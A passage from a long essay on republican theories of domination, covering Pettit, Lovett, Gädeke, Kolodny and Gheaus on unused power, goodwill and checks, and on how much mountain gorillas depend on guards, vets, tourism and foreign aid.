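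The policy may soon change again. In September 2026 President Trump told wildlife agencies to review the wolves' federal protection and consider ending it. According to KLCC's *Trump's removal of wolf protections would change little in the Pacific Northwest* (2026), the order was one of several measures meant to placate ranchers, who were angry about his plan to import more beef. Oregon and Washington would still protect wolves under their own policies, but wolves elsewhere could lose protection partly because of a dispute over the price of ground beef.

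A pet depends on its owner's goodwill partly because the owner controls it. A dog shut in a flat, for example, can't look for food. If the owner loses interest and leaves the dog at the side of a road, the control ends, but the dog may starve.

Exploitation can also give way to neglect. Suppose a company ships workers to a remote valley to dig copper. While the ore lasts, the company feeds them and keeps a doctor, because sick miners dig slowly. The miners can demand better food by threatening to stop work. Then the company finds a cheaper mine elsewhere. It stops sending supply boats, and the waste it leaves behind poisons the river. The company has nothing against the miners, but it no longer needs their labor, which was all they had to bargain with. Wright cites a remark attributed to the economist Joan Robinson, that the one thing worse for workers under capitalism than being exploited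 is not being exploited.

Leaving such mixtures aside, the relations compare as follows:

| Relation | What the stronger party wants | Whether it needs the weaker party | Typical harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Compliance | Not necessarily | Loss of freedom, and often dependence on the controller |
| Exploitation | A benefit, such as labour or meat | Yes, though often not any particular member | Confinement, overwork or slaughter |
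| Elimination | The weaker party gone | No | Death, up to extinction |
| Neglect | Something else entirely | No | Loss of food or habitat, up to extinction |

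## Is a person dominated by someone who never uses their power?

Some philosophers think that one agent can dominate another without controlling, exploiting or eliminating it, or doing anything else to it. They belong to the republican tradition, which is named after the Roman republic, not a modern political party. If they are right, anyone who depends on a more powerful agent's goodwill is already dominated by that agent, so there is little point in asking whether the gorilla comparison is about dependence or domination.

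### The kindly slaveholder

The word "domination" comes from *dominus*, the Roman word for a slave's owner. The political philosopher Philip Pettit explained in an interview with Persuasion that the Romans illustrated unfreedom with the example of a slave whose master is kind and gentle. Such a slave might never be beaten or given an unwelcome order, but the Romans still considered him unfree because he had a master.

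Pettit, who did much to revive the tradition, defined domination in 1997 in terms that Dorothea Gädeke (2020) quotes in *Does a Mugger Dominate?* One person dominates another to the extent that the first (1) can interfere with the other, (2) can do so arbitrarily, and (3) can do so in at least some choices that the other is in a position to make.

Pettit (2026) defines interference in *Domination and Subordination* as removing one of somebody's options, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a bicycle. Crushing it removes the owner's option of riding it, slashing a tyre replaces that option with riding it after a repair, and telling a gullible owner that only idiots ride bicycles misrepresents the option.

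Arbitrary power is unchecked power, as in Lovett's definition. A slaveholder who has a good reason for every order still has arbitrary power, because nothing except his own judgement stops him from giving orders without one. The third condition allows for partial domination. For example, an employer who can sack a worker for speaking out at an election has power over what she says, but probably not over whom she marries. Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it affects the "basic liberties", the choices that matter most for living well in a given society, such as speaking, moving house and making contracts.

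The argument that dependence on goodwill is already domination then goes as follows:

1. One party dominates another if it has an unchecked power to interfere in the other's choices, whether or not it uses the power.
2. Goodwill is not a check.
3. Therefore a stronger party dominates anyone who has only its goodwill for protection.

Pettit uses Nora, from Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, to argue that a person can be dominated by someone who never uses their power. As Prospect's *Just freedom* describes the case, her husband Torvald has enormous power over her, but he denies her nothing and doesn't interfere with her choices. If being free just meant being left alone, which was roughly Isaiah Berlin's view, Nora would be free. Pettit thinks she isn't, because she can do what she likes only as long as Torvald lets her.

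He also offers an "eyeball test", under which people have enough protection from one another when they can look each other in the eye without good reason for the fear or deference that a power to interfere might inspire. The test depends on whether they have good reason to be afraid, whatever they feel. A timid person's fear of somebody harmless therefore doesn't count. A slave has good reason to be afraid even if he is brave and fears nobody. Nora fails the test however relaxed she feels, because Torvald could take back everything he allows her.

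Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't cover every kind of dependence. O'Shea's patient who can't drive depends on her relatives' goodwill, but they wouldn't be interfering with her if they refused her a lift. The argument works best for people who depend on others not to interfere with them.

Republican domination also includes cases where there is no goodwill to depend on. An owner who lives abroad might leave his slaves alone out of laziness. He could still start giving orders whenever he liked, so on Pettit's definition he dominates them just as the kind owner does.

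### Gentle giants and cheap domination

Matthew Kramer objects to the claim that unused power is enough for domination. He imagines a gentle giant who could overpower anyone around him but never would. If the claim is true, the giant dominates his neighbours. Marilyn Friedman adds the example of persuasive people who could talk the gullible out of their savings. Republicans think the state should reduce domination, so they might have to ask it to address differences in strength and persuasiveness, an implication the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "unsavory".

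If nearly everybody dominates somebody, domination is ordinary and hardly worth complaining about. Philosophers call this the problem of "cheap domination".

Groups make the problem worse, because almost anything a person does could be stopped by some set of people if they joined forces. A class of students could chase their professor off campus. Frank Lovett replied in 2022 that a group can dominate only if its members have already solved the problem of acting together, or are just about to. A student who charges the lectern can't expect the others to follow, so the professor can ignore the possibility. But if a homeless man walks into an expensive restaurant hoping to use the toilet, any diner who wants him out can count on the other diners and the staff, so he has to take the possibility of being thrown out seriously.

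That deals with groups but not with the giant, who needs no help. Lovett can appeal here to penalties, which he thinks make a would-be abuser "ignorable". If the giant would go to prison for hitting someone, his neighbours needn't plan their lives around his strength. This seems right if the police could arrest the giant. If he is too strong for the police, his neighbours are at his mercy, and it no longer sounds so silly to say that he dominates them.

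Friedman's solution is to count only actual or attempted interference as domination. This excludes the gentle giant, but it also excludes cases that republicans were right to notice. Victoria Costa points out that some women escape interference by flattering, placating or avoiding the men who have power over them. On Friedman's definition, a wife whose husband never hits her because she never disagrees with him would not be dominated, which is strange because it implies that a woman could end her domination by being more obedient.

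Corey Katz gives an example that supports Friedman's view. Suppose Columbus had sailed around the edges of the Americas and never landed. Europeans would still have had the power to destroy the peoples who lived there, but it would be odd to call this a history of European domination. Katz concludes that domination consists in harm to people who can't resist it. He also wants an account based on harm because people alive now can injure future generations, whose choices nobody can interfere with today.

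The Columbus case is less damaging to Pettit than it looks, because Pettit has never thought that just any power is enough for domination. Gädeke sets out two restrictions that Pettit places on the power. The stronger party must have a capacity that is more or less ready for use, not one it has yet to develop, and it must know that it has this capacity and that the other party is vulnerable. A Columbus who never landed might not have known there was anybody to conquer. If he had known, and had spent years offshore with an army that nobody could stop, the people on the beach would have had a serious complaint before he landed. Still, Katz is right about how people ordinarily use the word "domination". Historians who write about European domination, for example, mean what Europeans did.

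Gädeke thinks Pettit's restrictions don't go far enough. She imagines a mugger with a gun in a park. If he dominates everyone he could shoot, then he dominates a sunbather who hasn't noticed him, which seems too broad. If he dominates only the person he is pointing the gun at, then the domination seems to consist in the interference, and Pettit's account loses its distinctive claim that people can be dominated without being interfered with. Requiring the mugger to have noticed his potential victims reduces the number of people who count as dominated, but doesn't explain why any of them do.

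Gädeke's solution is that domination requires power that laws or social norms keep in place. An ordinary mugger is dangerous, but he can rob people only while circumstances favour him, and he will be punished if the police catch him. In a sexist society that tolerates the mugging of women, the same armed man would dominate the women he noticed in the park but not the men, because he could rob women without being punished. Gädeke objects to a lasting inequality of status, in which only some people's complaints count.

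This is a good explanation of why slavery and traditional marriage are worse than a dangerous evening in the park. It also narrows the conclusion of the argument from goodwill. A hitchhiker depends on her driver's goodwill between stops, but he doesn't dominate her if their society would punish him for hurting her. Gädeke gives no credit to kindness in reaching this result. A husband in a sexist society dominates his wife because of his position, whether he enjoys his privileges or resents them.

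Her account is limited to relations among humans, where nobody can keep power over others for long unless third parties go along with it. She sets aside the possibility of a deity or an alien so powerful that it wouldn't need such support. A giant whom no police force could arrest is close to that case.

### Could a good character be a check?

Pettit requires external checks that remove the stronger party's option to interfere or make interference something they wouldn't even consider. The only inner restraints he accepts are those that disable a person in the way a deep-seated neurosis might. Lovett wrote in 2010 that self-restraint by the powerful can't even reduce domination. They have little choice, because if kindness were a sufficient check, the slave of a kind master would be free, and the example that motivates the theory would count against it.

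It is odd that an owner's neurosis could free a slave when an owner's virtue couldn't. A republican might answer that a neurotic owner can't interfere, while a virtuous owner has decided not to and might change their mind. A kind owner might also interfere for the slave's own good, for example by forbidding the slave to marry a gambler. Goodwill makes cruelty less likely, but it often encourages well-meant interference.

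The philosopher Nikolas Kirby challenges this answer by comparing the gentle giant with a deterred criminal. Republicans rely on the criminal law to protect people from one another, but the law mostly discourages assault without making it impossible. A man who would happily rob his neighbour, but stays at home because he is afraid of prison, is still physically able to rob him. Like the giant, he could interfere but prefers not to. If the capacity to interfere is enough for domination, then the law hasn't freed the criminal's neighbour. If a strong enough reason not to interfere removes the domination, then it isn't clear why the giant's kindness shouldn't count as one.

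One reply is that domination requires the power to interfere with impunity. The criminal lacks that power because he would go to prison, but the giant has it if nobody can punish him, even though he happens not to use it. This seems to be the right reply for republicans, because a penalty still works when the person it restrains becomes less kind. But it means giving up the simple claim that being able to interfere is enough for domination. Kirby thinks the theory needs a bigger change, and would define domination as the arbitrary power to decide the rules about interference. A slaveholder has that power over his slaves, while a criminal can't decide whether robbery is legal.

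A penalty also depends on people's will, because police officers have to make the arrest and judges have to pass the sentence. A man whom the law protects from his neighbour therefore still depends on other people doing their jobs. He is safer than the slave because many people would have to fail him at once. One could conclude from this that safety is what matters, and that checks are just an especially reliable way of making interference unlikely.

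Kramer and Ian Carter largely accept this conclusion. They defend "pure negative" freedom, on which only physical prevention makes a person unfree. As Lars Moen explains in *The Republican Dilemma* (2020), they grant that their concept differs from Pettit's but argue that the difference doesn't matter for judging how free somebody is or deciding how to make a society freer. Gädeke quotes Jeremy Waldron as saying that what matters is "the prospect of interference, not the mere potential".

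Suppose one employer may legally sack workers for their political opinions, and there is a 1 per cent chance each year that he will do it to a given worker. Another employer is forbidden by law to do this, but there is a 1 per cent chance each year that he will do it to a given worker anyway and get away with it. If only the probability matters, workers at the two firms are equally secure. Pettit would say that both groups have reason to worry about the 1 per cent, but that workers at the first firm can also complain that they are free to speak only because their employer lets them. He thinks this complaint would remain however small the probability became.

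Republicans often reply to the probability view by pointing to flattery. A slave can make a beating less likely by grovelling, and it would be perverse to say that this makes him freer. But Kramer and Carter can agree. The slave avoids the beating only by giving up the option of speaking his mind without being punished, and they can count that as a loss of freedom.

The disagreement is sharpest when the owner's kindness is practically certain and the slave doesn't have to do anything to keep it. On the probability view, the slave is then nearly free, at least from interference by his owner. Pettit finds this unacceptable, but the eyeball test doesn't obviously support him. If everyone knows that the owner will never interfere, it is hard to say what good reason the slave has to be afraid, so Pettit has to insist that the owner's power is itself a reason for fear.

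In practice, kindness is rarely that certain. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the owner turns cruel, or dies and leaves the slave to a cruel heir, the slave has about a 55 per cent chance of coming under a cruel owner within forty years. Someone who cared only about probabilities would still have a strong reason to abolish slavery. Moen reaches a similar conclusion about Pettit's theory as a whole: the institutions that would provide the protection it requires would also promote pure negative freedom, so the two views lead to the same policies. Moen thinks republicans could make their ideal distinct, but only by shaping citizens' preferences more than a society with many ways of life should accept.

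Melvin Rogers criticises republicans for giving character too little weight. He draws on nineteenth-century Black American writers such as Martin Delany and David Walker, who objected both to white Americans' power and to their contempt for Black people. On this view, legal checks were necessary but couldn't remove the belief that Black people were worth less. If Rogers is right, the stronger party's attitude matters even where its power is checked.

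### Parents and children

Parents are the hardest test for the claim that goodwill is no check on power, because most people think a loving parent is just what a child needs. Pettit accepts that in a state of nature, where no law restrains anyone, caring and uncaring parents alike would dominate their children. Friedman observes that anyone who can clean a wound can also infect it. A carer needs the freedom to respond to whatever happens, and could use that freedom to do harm.

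The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues in *Republican Families?* that parents dominate a child if they can set back the child's interests with impunity, even if they never do. She thinks the usual republican accounts of a check on power don't fit small children, because a two-year-old can't sensibly control how her parents use their power or understand a set of public rules. Gheaus therefore returns to an older idea of Pettit's, that power is arbitrary when it doesn't track the interests of the people under it. These have to be the child's real interests, not just her wishes, since a child may wish for a fifth ice cream.

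By this standard, all parents dominate their children to some degree. Parents in many countries are allowed to refuse a vaccine that would benefit their child, or to dismiss a nanny the child loves and stop the two from meeting again. In *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination* (2021), Gheaus rejects some republicans' suggestion of relying on parents' virtue, because it is inconsistent with the rest of republican theory. Republicans don't accept the good character of kings or slaveholders as a safeguard, and the evidence on child abuse and neglect gives them no reason to make an exception for parents.

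Gheaus thinks children would lose too much under the obvious alternative, which is to supervise parents much more closely. Parents make too many small decisions every day, often in a hurry, for anyone to review them all. Children also need intimacy with the people who raise them, and constant monitoring would destroy it. She also suggests that being close to someone may simply involve being vulnerable to them, in which case a child whom nobody could hurt wouldn't be close to anybody.

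Gheaus concludes that societies should minimise the domination of children rather than try to abolish it. The main change she proposes is to end parents' right to shut other adults out of a child's life when this doesn't serve the child. All children would go to day care from an early age, and each would have something like a secular godparent. A child whose parents treated her badly could then turn to another adult who knew her well. This would work even if the parents' characters didn't change, as republicans think a check on power should.

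Gheaus accepts that unused power dominates and that kindness doesn't remove the domination but, unusually, she thinks some domination is worth having. She suspects the same is true of love between adults, although adults can usually leave. If she is right, domination in the republican sense is something to regret in a relationship, but it doesn't settle whether the relationship should change, because the domination may be inseparable from something more important.

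### What a check has to be

Pettit argues that adults must control the power they are subject to. Citizens can control a government through elections, independent courts, and the freedom to protest. When a citizen doesn't get her way, for example because the government decides to build a prison near her house, Pettit asks whether she has good reason to think that it was just tough luck and that the decision didn't depend on officials being hostile or indifferent to her. Checks other than laws may also be enough, such as when rich people don't bully their neighbours because everyone would shun them for it.

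A familiar objection is that whoever controls the state must be at least as powerful as the state. Thomas Simpson and Niko Kolodny argue that a people strong enough to check its government could dominate any single citizen. Pettit replies that people who can act together for one purpose can't necessarily do so for every purpose. Drivers avoid collisions together by following the rules of the road, but this doesn't give them a plan for attacking cyclists together.

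In his earlier work, Lovett set a less demanding condition. He thought power stops being arbitrary when effective, commonly known rules reliably constrain it, whoever wrote them. He imagined a dominant group that agrees to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. The rules suit the group, and the people under it had no say in them. Lovett still thought this would reduce domination, because the powerful could no longer do whatever they wanted. He even said that apartheid might have ceased to be domination if officials had strictly followed explicit rules, though it would have remained oppressive for other reasons.

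This is partly right. If the law lets an official put a man in the stocks but forbids whipping him, and the courts enforce it, the man is a little less at the official's mercy. But Blunt points out that such rules help most against individuals, such as a neighbour with a large collection of guns. They help much less when the rules themselves favour one group and only that group can change them. By 2022 Lovett was claiming only that almost any public constraint can reduce domination, which is easier to accept than the claim about apartheid.

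If the stronger party can repeal the rule whenever it likes, or dismiss the judges, the rule only records its current intentions, and the weaker party is back to relying on goodwill. If repeal would be slow, difficult or impossible without other people's agreement, the rule is a check even if the weaker party had no part in writing it. Pettit's demand for control goes further, since people could be safe under rules they had no power to change. But control also gives them a way to improve the rules and some protection against losing them.

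The weaker party might also be able to retaliate. Andreas Schmidt describes two equally fast gunslingers, each of whom could kill the other at any moment, and thinks that each dominates the other. This example persuaded Lovett to stop requiring an inequality of power for domination. Gheaus uses the example of divorcing spouses to explain why retaliation is an unreliable check. Each may be able to ruin something the other cares about, but people who hate each other are often willing to get hurt themselves to hurt the other.

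### Kolodny's alternative and Pettit's reply

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Kolodny argues that the basic complaint about having a master is that one ranks below another person, which he calls subordination. He thinks republicans have misdescribed this complaint. Pettit's paper is largely a response to the book. As Pettit presents the view, one person can subordinate another by having power over them, by having more power over other people than they have, or by enjoying more regard for no good reason. Subordination is less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, when something tempers it, for example when it is brief or easy to escape.

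A difference in power isn't enough for subordination. It also requires that the stronger person use the power or welcome having it, or that the weaker person submit, for instance by being afraid or feeling grateful that nothing bad has happened. So the stronger person's attitude can matter, which Pettit denies. If Torvald never uses his legal power over Nora and sincerely regrets having it, and Nora doesn't defer to him, he doesn't subordinate her. On Pettit's account he still dominates her, and only a change in the law or social norms could end that.

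Kolodny's account explains why a humble superior is much easier to live with than an arrogant one. But Pettit points out that, on this account, if the weaker party can help end her subordination by being defiant, she may be partly to blame when it continues. It seems unfair to tell Nora that she should have been more defiant when Torvald could have thrown her out of the house, and her first complaint would surely be about his power.

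Kolodny's main objection to republicans is that they worry about mere possibilities. Others could conceivably band together and mistreat almost anyone, so if that possibility were enough for domination, nobody could escape it. Pettit answers by distinguishing two kinds of possibility. It may be possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with someone, as it is for Torvald, or merely possible *that* such an agent will come to exist, as when strangers might one day form a gang. Torvald already has his power even if he never uses it, just as a bridge can be strong even if nobody has driven a lorry over it. The gang doesn't exist, so it has no power over anyone, and people should worry about it only in proportion to how likely it is to form.

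The distinction seems sound, but Pettit supports it with a more doubtful claim, that an agent must know about its power in order to dominate. In his view, people who would each gladly join in persecuting someone, but don't know that the others would too, don't dominate that person. Kolodny objects that ignorance is hardly an external constraint, and that people will probably discover such a power. Pettit considers the first point irrelevant. He accepts the second, but says it shows only that domination is likely to begin, not that it has begun.

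A man might inherit every house in a village, along with the right to evict anyone, but not yet have opened the lawyer's letter telling him so. By Pettit's account, he doesn't dominate the villagers until he reads it, and then he does, even if he immediately resolves never to evict anybody. There is some sense in this, since he can't choose to use a power he doesn't know about. But Pettit's theory was supposed to make the villagers' freedom independent of their landlord's state of mind. If his good intentions can't protect them because intentions change, it is hard to see why his ignorance should, when he could open the letter at any time. The weaker party needs to know whether anything would stop the stronger one from using its power once it learned of it.

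### Where the distinction survives

These accounts give different answers about a kind master, and about weaker parties who have only goodwill to protect them:

| Account | Does a master who never interferes dominate his slave? | Is dependence on goodwill already domination? |
|---|---|---|
| Pettit | Yes | Yes, if the stronger party can interfere and knows it |
| Lovett | Yes, unless enforced public rules restrain him | Yes, where there are no such rules |
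| Gädeke | Yes, because law and custom support his position | Only if laws or norms keep the power in place |
| Gheaus | Yes | Yes, but it is sometimes worth accepting |
| Friedman | No | No |
| Katz | No, if he does no harm | No |
| Kramer and Carter | They ask how likely he is to interfere | They ask how likely interference is |
| Kolodny | He doesn't subordinate the slave if he doesn't welcome his power and the slave doesn't submit | No, though it may lead to subordination |

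The case for republican domination is strong where a stronger party could interfere at will and nobody could punish it, but weak where the power is fleeting or somebody would punish its use. Goodwill doesn't count as the relevant kind of check, because such a check is supposed to work when goodwill fails. But goodwill does lower the risk of interference, which the weaker party has every reason to care about.

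Even someone who fully agrees with Pettit must distinguish unchecked power from what the stronger party does with it. Gädeke says that a husband who rapes his wife does something worse than one who merely could, although both dominate their wives. It is worse because of the harm, not because he dominates her more. Republicans can call both men dominators, but they need another term to mark this difference. The violent husband engages in "active domination", while Torvald, as Pettit describes him, has only unchecked power. Torvald could turn violent without any change in the law. A violent husband could reform, but that would not protect his wife against a relapse.

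## Protected apes: the mountain gorillas

Mountain gorillas live in the wild in only two places. A little over half live on the Virunga Massif, a range of volcanoes where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) meet. The rest live in and around Bwindi Impenetrable National Park in Uganda. Nora mainly needed Torvald not to interfere with her, but these gorillas also need active support, such as the removal of poachers' snares. Biologists have followed some of the Virunga gorillas since 1967, so researchers can estimate how much difference the support makes.

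### Guards and vets

The Virunga gorillas live in about 450 square kilometres of forest, surrounded in places by more than 800 people per square kilometre. Their number fell from 275 to 254 during the 1970s, as people destroyed parts of the forest and poached in the rest. Few poachers wanted gorilla meat. Most gorillas that died in snares died through neglect, since the snares were meant for antelope. However, some poachers killed gorillas while capturing infants to sell as pets.

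Conservationists stepped up their work in the 1980s. *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (Robbins, Gray and colleagues, 2011) divides this work into two kinds. "Conventional" conservation, such as patrols, law enforcement and community projects, is meant to reduce the harm people do. "Extreme" conservation is meant to increase the good they do, mainly by watching over individual animals and treating them when sick or hurt. All the Virunga gorillas received conventional conservation, but only the habituated ones, which had lost their fear of people through repeated harmless contact, also received extreme conservation.

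Even the conventional protection was unusually intensive. The parks had more than 50 field staff per 100 square kilometres, over 20 times the global average, who collected more than 1,500 snares a year. Each habituated group also had its own team of guards, who stayed with it during daylight.

Robbins and colleagues combined six censuses with records of births, deaths and movements in the habituated groups from 1967 to 2008. These groups grew from 30 gorillas to 339, or 6.6 per cent a year, partly because field staff habituated another 122 gorillas. After correcting for these additions and for movement between groups, the researchers found that the habituated gorillas increased by 4.1 per cent a year, while the unhabituated ones declined by 0.7 per cent a year. The habituated gorillas did better in all five intervals between censuses.

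Over forty years, roughly the length of the study, a population of 100 gorillas would change as follows:

with guards and vets: 100 × 1.041⁴⁰ ≈ 500

with conventional protection only: 100 × 0.993⁴⁰ ≈ 76

Robbins and colleagues also projected the habituated population's growth from its birth and death rates at each age. This gave a lower growth rate of 3.1 per cent, at which 100 gorillas would still become about 340.

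To estimate how much of the gap was due to the vets, the researchers counted 112 treatments: 42 for snare wounds, 42 for respiratory disease and 28 for other problems. If all the treated gorillas had died, the habituated groups would have grown by 2.2 per cent a year. The vets could account for at most 1.9 percentage points of the 4.8-point gap in growth rates, or about 40 per cent. The true share is probably smaller, because some of the gorillas would have recovered without treatment, although vets usually waited until a gorilla's life was in danger.

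Robbins and colleagues attribute most of the rest to the guards, who kept poachers away and spotted gorillas that needed a vet. They inferred the guards' effect from what the other explanations didn't account for, rather than measuring it directly. Even with the guards, militias shot 15 habituated gorillas during the study, villagers and poachers killed eight, and three died in snares.

### Other explanations for the gap

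People chose which gorilla groups to habituate instead of assigning the two kinds of protection at random, and they may have chosen groups that were easier to reach or already safer.

Robbins and colleagues tested several other explanations. They simulated the habituated population 1,000 times to see how much its growth rate might vary by chance, and the standard deviation was only 0.4 percentage points. Some groups' ranges had about 16 times as much food per square metre as others', but this had no detectable effect on how well females reproduced. Females did no worse in large groups, and the gorillas had no natural predators.

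None of these tests rules out a difference in poaching. If poachers set more snares where the unhabituated groups lived, those groups would have done worse even with the same guards and vets. The guards might also have driven some poachers towards gorillas that nobody was watching, which would make the benefit of guarding look larger than it was. Robbins and colleagues recommend better patrols, particularly where unhabituated groups range, so they evidently thought those gorillas needed more protection.

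The study also includes no unprotected gorillas, and this limit matters more for measuring dependence. Robbins and colleagues nonetheless conclude from indirect evidence that conventional protection prevented a severe decline. Other great ape populations fell sharply while the Virunga population grew by about 1 per cent a year overall, and it is hard to believe that 1,500 more snares a year would have made no difference.

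On the other hand, the whole Virunga population had been shrinking by about 0.8 per cent a year in the 1970s, before protection intensified. The unhabituated gorillas' average decline of 0.7 per cent a year was hardly any slower. Conventional protection may still have helped a lot, because the danger grew from the 1990s on, when soldiers and refugees occupied areas in and around the parks. But the study can't show how fast the unhabituated gorillas would have declined without patrols.

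### How many there are now

The usual figure for the world's mountain gorillas, 1,063, combines 604 from a census of the Virungas in 2015 and 2016 with 459 from a census of the Bwindi area published as the 2018 count. In September 2026, allAfrica reported that the population "has risen to 1,063" from about 300 in 1990, as though the total were new. The comparison is also misleading, because the earlier figure seems to cover only the Virungas, where Robbins and colleagues put the population at 320 in 1989. According to Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026), there were fewer than 620 mountain gorillas in the 1980s. If so, the total had risen by about 70 per cent by the last censuses, an impressive increase for an animal that breeds so slowly.

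The census of the Virungas probably missed some gorillas. *Ecological drivers of helminth infection patterns in the Virunga Massif* (Petrželková, Samaš and colleagues, 2022) gives an estimate of 639 to 669 for the same years, which would bring the total to about 1,100. It also reports that almost all of the population's growth since the 1980s came from the habituated groups.

Uganda began a new census in 2025. In Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026), a Ugandan wildlife official said, without giving a number, that preliminary data showed an increase. The final count was still pending in late October 2026.

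### Why people keep protecting them

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) has a measure called "conservation dependence", which resembles the subtraction used earlier for the valley people. It is how much a species' condition would be expected to deteriorate over the next ten years if all conservation stopped (IUCN, 2020). In August 2026 the IUCN released its first assessment of the eastern gorilla on this system, with contributions from more than 60 experts. According to Senckenberg, they concluded that without continued protection the mountain gorillas' recent gains "could quickly be reversed". This is expert judgement, since nobody has tested it by withdrawing the protection.

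But conservation could continue without goodwill, because people who cared nothing for gorillas might still guard them for the money they bring in. Nearly 20,000 tourists visited habituated groups in Rwanda in 2008, earning the park service about $8 million. In Uganda, gorilla tourism at Bwindi and the smaller Mgahinga park brought in 398.8 billion shillings over the four financial years to 2026, according to allAfrica. That was about two-thirds of combined park revenues. A Ugandan official at the World Gorilla Day celebrations in September called gorillas "a key tourism asset".

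Uganda also shares some of the income from gorilla tourism with people who live near the gorillas and might otherwise see them mainly as a threat to their crops. The wildlife authority paid communities around the two parks 2.97 billion shillings in the year to June 2025, only about 3 per cent of what the tourism earned in an average year.

Self-interest seems to have protected the gorillas even during war. Robbins and colleagues think the gorillas escaped far greater losses because people in the area don't traditionally eat them and because all sides in the fighting recognised what tourism was worth. Neither reason requires goodwill, since the second is self-interest and the first is a kind of indifference, in that people have less use for a dead gorilla.

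Events in the DRC in 2026 suggest that tourism doesn't fully explain why the gorillas are protected. Virunga National Park closed to tourists because of fighting and an Ebola outbreak, but its director, Emmanuel de Merode, says in NPR's *A park famed for rare gorillas gears up to fight Ebola* (2026) that about 200 rangers stayed around the gorillas. Militia attacks killed at least two park staff in late May and two more on the morning of the interview. The rangers draw salaries and the park presumably hopes the tourists will return, so this doesn't prove that goodwill keeps the rangers there. But it does show that protection can continue through a break in tourist income if the money comes from somewhere else.

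Some of that money comes from abroad. The European Union and UNESCO support the trackers who follow the gorillas in the Congolese park, according to allAfrica's *Une 11e naissance de gorille de montagne enregistrée en 2026 à Virunga* (2026). Across the Virungas, conservation charities and tourism paid for most of the field staff. Robbins and colleagues found that the charities' money was especially important during armed conflict, which keeps tourists away. Someone in Berlin who gives to a gorilla charity is unlikely to make money from gorillas, so they probably give because they care about them.

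Goodwill probably also helped create the tourism. International attention to the gorillas grew in the late 1970s and 1980s, when researchers publicised how few were left and conservationists began getting groups of gorillas used to visitors as part of the effort to save them. If so, people who cared about gorillas set up a business that gave other people a selfish reason to keep them alive. This made the gorillas less dependent on goodwill, though only while tourists wanted to come. Tourism itself probably depends partly on goodwill, since many tourists presumably like gorillas and might stop paying if they came to see them as just another large animal.

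The law also helps protect the gorillas. Their forests are national parks, and the Dian Fossey Gorilla Fund's director in Rwanda, quoted by Senckenberg, lists strong law enforcement among the reasons for the recovery. The threat of arrest may deter some poachers, but the law is little use against a militia that can outgun the rangers. Gorillas also can't report a crime or take a park service to court, and the governments that made the parks could shrink or abolish them.

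### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the Trump administration ordered a halt to US foreign aid. Ferris reports in *The struggle to protect wildlife around the world* that, according to leaked files from USAID, the main American aid agency, the cancelled grants included more than $300 million for biodiversity projects in Africa. A worker at an unnamed national park in the eastern DRC said the park had lost a grant of more than $5 million "functionally overnight".

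Some conservation groups drew on their savings, while others dismissed staff or cut patrols. The charity that helps protect Zambia's Lower Zambezi National Park cut its patrols after losing $900,000 of American funding that it had expected over four years. Its fundraising manager warned that some areas would suffer if it could send out only six patrol teams a week instead of ten. Mountain gorillas depend on patrols too. If a habituated group lost its guards, poachers could approach it more easily than a group that runs from people.

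It isn't clear yet whether the cuts have harmed mountain gorillas. By July 22, 2026, trackers had recorded 11 births in the Congolese park that year, which is encouraging, but that count doesn't include deaths. Gorillas also breed slowly, so the effects of a ranger shortage could take years to show up in a census, and the money could run out well before then.

The cuts to human healthcare may also threaten gorillas. Ebola kills 98 per cent of infected gorillas by some estimates, and scientists believe it killed tens of thousands of western lowland gorillas in Central Africa in the early 2000s. Kent and Hansler (2026), in *US funding cuts have hampered response to the deadly Ebola crisis*, report that aid workers blamed American cuts for delays in detecting the 2026 outbreak. A senior State Department official denied that the administration's changes had hampered its response.

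International help was so scarce that Virunga National Park used its own resources. NPR reports that the park was paying for five screening posts for travellers, at $44,000 each, and lent five vehicles to the health services. De Merode was reasonably confident that the gorillas would be safe, partly because there had been only one case in Goma, about 20 kilometres from them.

This could happen without anyone in Washington wanting fewer gorillas, or even thinking about them. The savings were also small for the US government. Ferris reports that USAID spent $375.4 million, or 0.6 per cent of its budget, on biodiversity worldwide in 2023.

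### Herding, disease and crowding

People who protect gorillas also control them to some extent. On October 28, 2026, the International Gorilla Conservation Programme, a coalition of conservation charities, presented an assessment of gorilla tourism in Uganda and Rwanda. It found that people had tried to herd gorillas towards places convenient for tourists, allAfrica reports. People who herd gorillas control them much as farmers control cattle. The assessment also mentions unregulated tipping, which probably gives guides a reason to make sure tourists get a good view.

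Lodges also influence the gorillas' movements, though less deliberately. Their reflective windows and tempting plants can draw gorillas towards buildings and people. The assessment raises concerns about gorillas moving into farmland more often and about changes in their diet, stress levels and body condition.

The assessment, which the programme was still finalising in October, draws on answers from 250 people, including tourists, tour operators, park managers and local residents. It can't establish how often people herd gorillas, or how far tourism caused the other changes, but it suggests that the existing rules aren't working very well. Of the respondents, 95.2 per cent had pledged to follow responsible practices, but only 33.2 per cent had told tourists about the pledge.

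The most serious danger from visitors is disease. Tourists and researchers in the Virungas are supposed to stay at least seven metres from the gorillas, but thick vegetation makes this difficult, and the gorillas sometimes come closer. During the 2011 study, vets monitored 17 outbreaks of respiratory disease in the habituated groups, which affected more than 245 gorillas. Sixteen gorillas died of such diseases, though Robbins and colleagues didn't know whether people had infected them. Petrželková and colleagues found that habituation made little difference to the parasitic worms in gorillas' dung.

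Whether gorilla tourism counts as exploitation depends on what the gorillas lose. A gorilla loses very little by walking a hundred metres out of its way so that someone can photograph it, but it can also catch a fatal infection from the visitor, and the park keeps the entrance fee either way. However, the fee may also pay for guards who stop poachers from killing the rest of the group, so most habituated gorillas probably gain from tourism overall.

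The gorillas' success has also left them running out of room. Their numbers at Bwindi are growing but their forest isn't, according to ABC News' *Ugandans plant trees near national park to keep people out* (2026). People there are planting trees outside the park so that they have less reason to cut down those inside it. In one part of the Virungas, the density of groups tripled, and vets diagnosed several severe cases of stomach inflammation in adults. Petrželková and colleagues found more of one kind of intestinal worm where gorillas lived closer together, and suggest that these worms may now be limiting the population's growth. The gorillas already depend on people for protection and veterinary care, and they depend on people for any additional land too.

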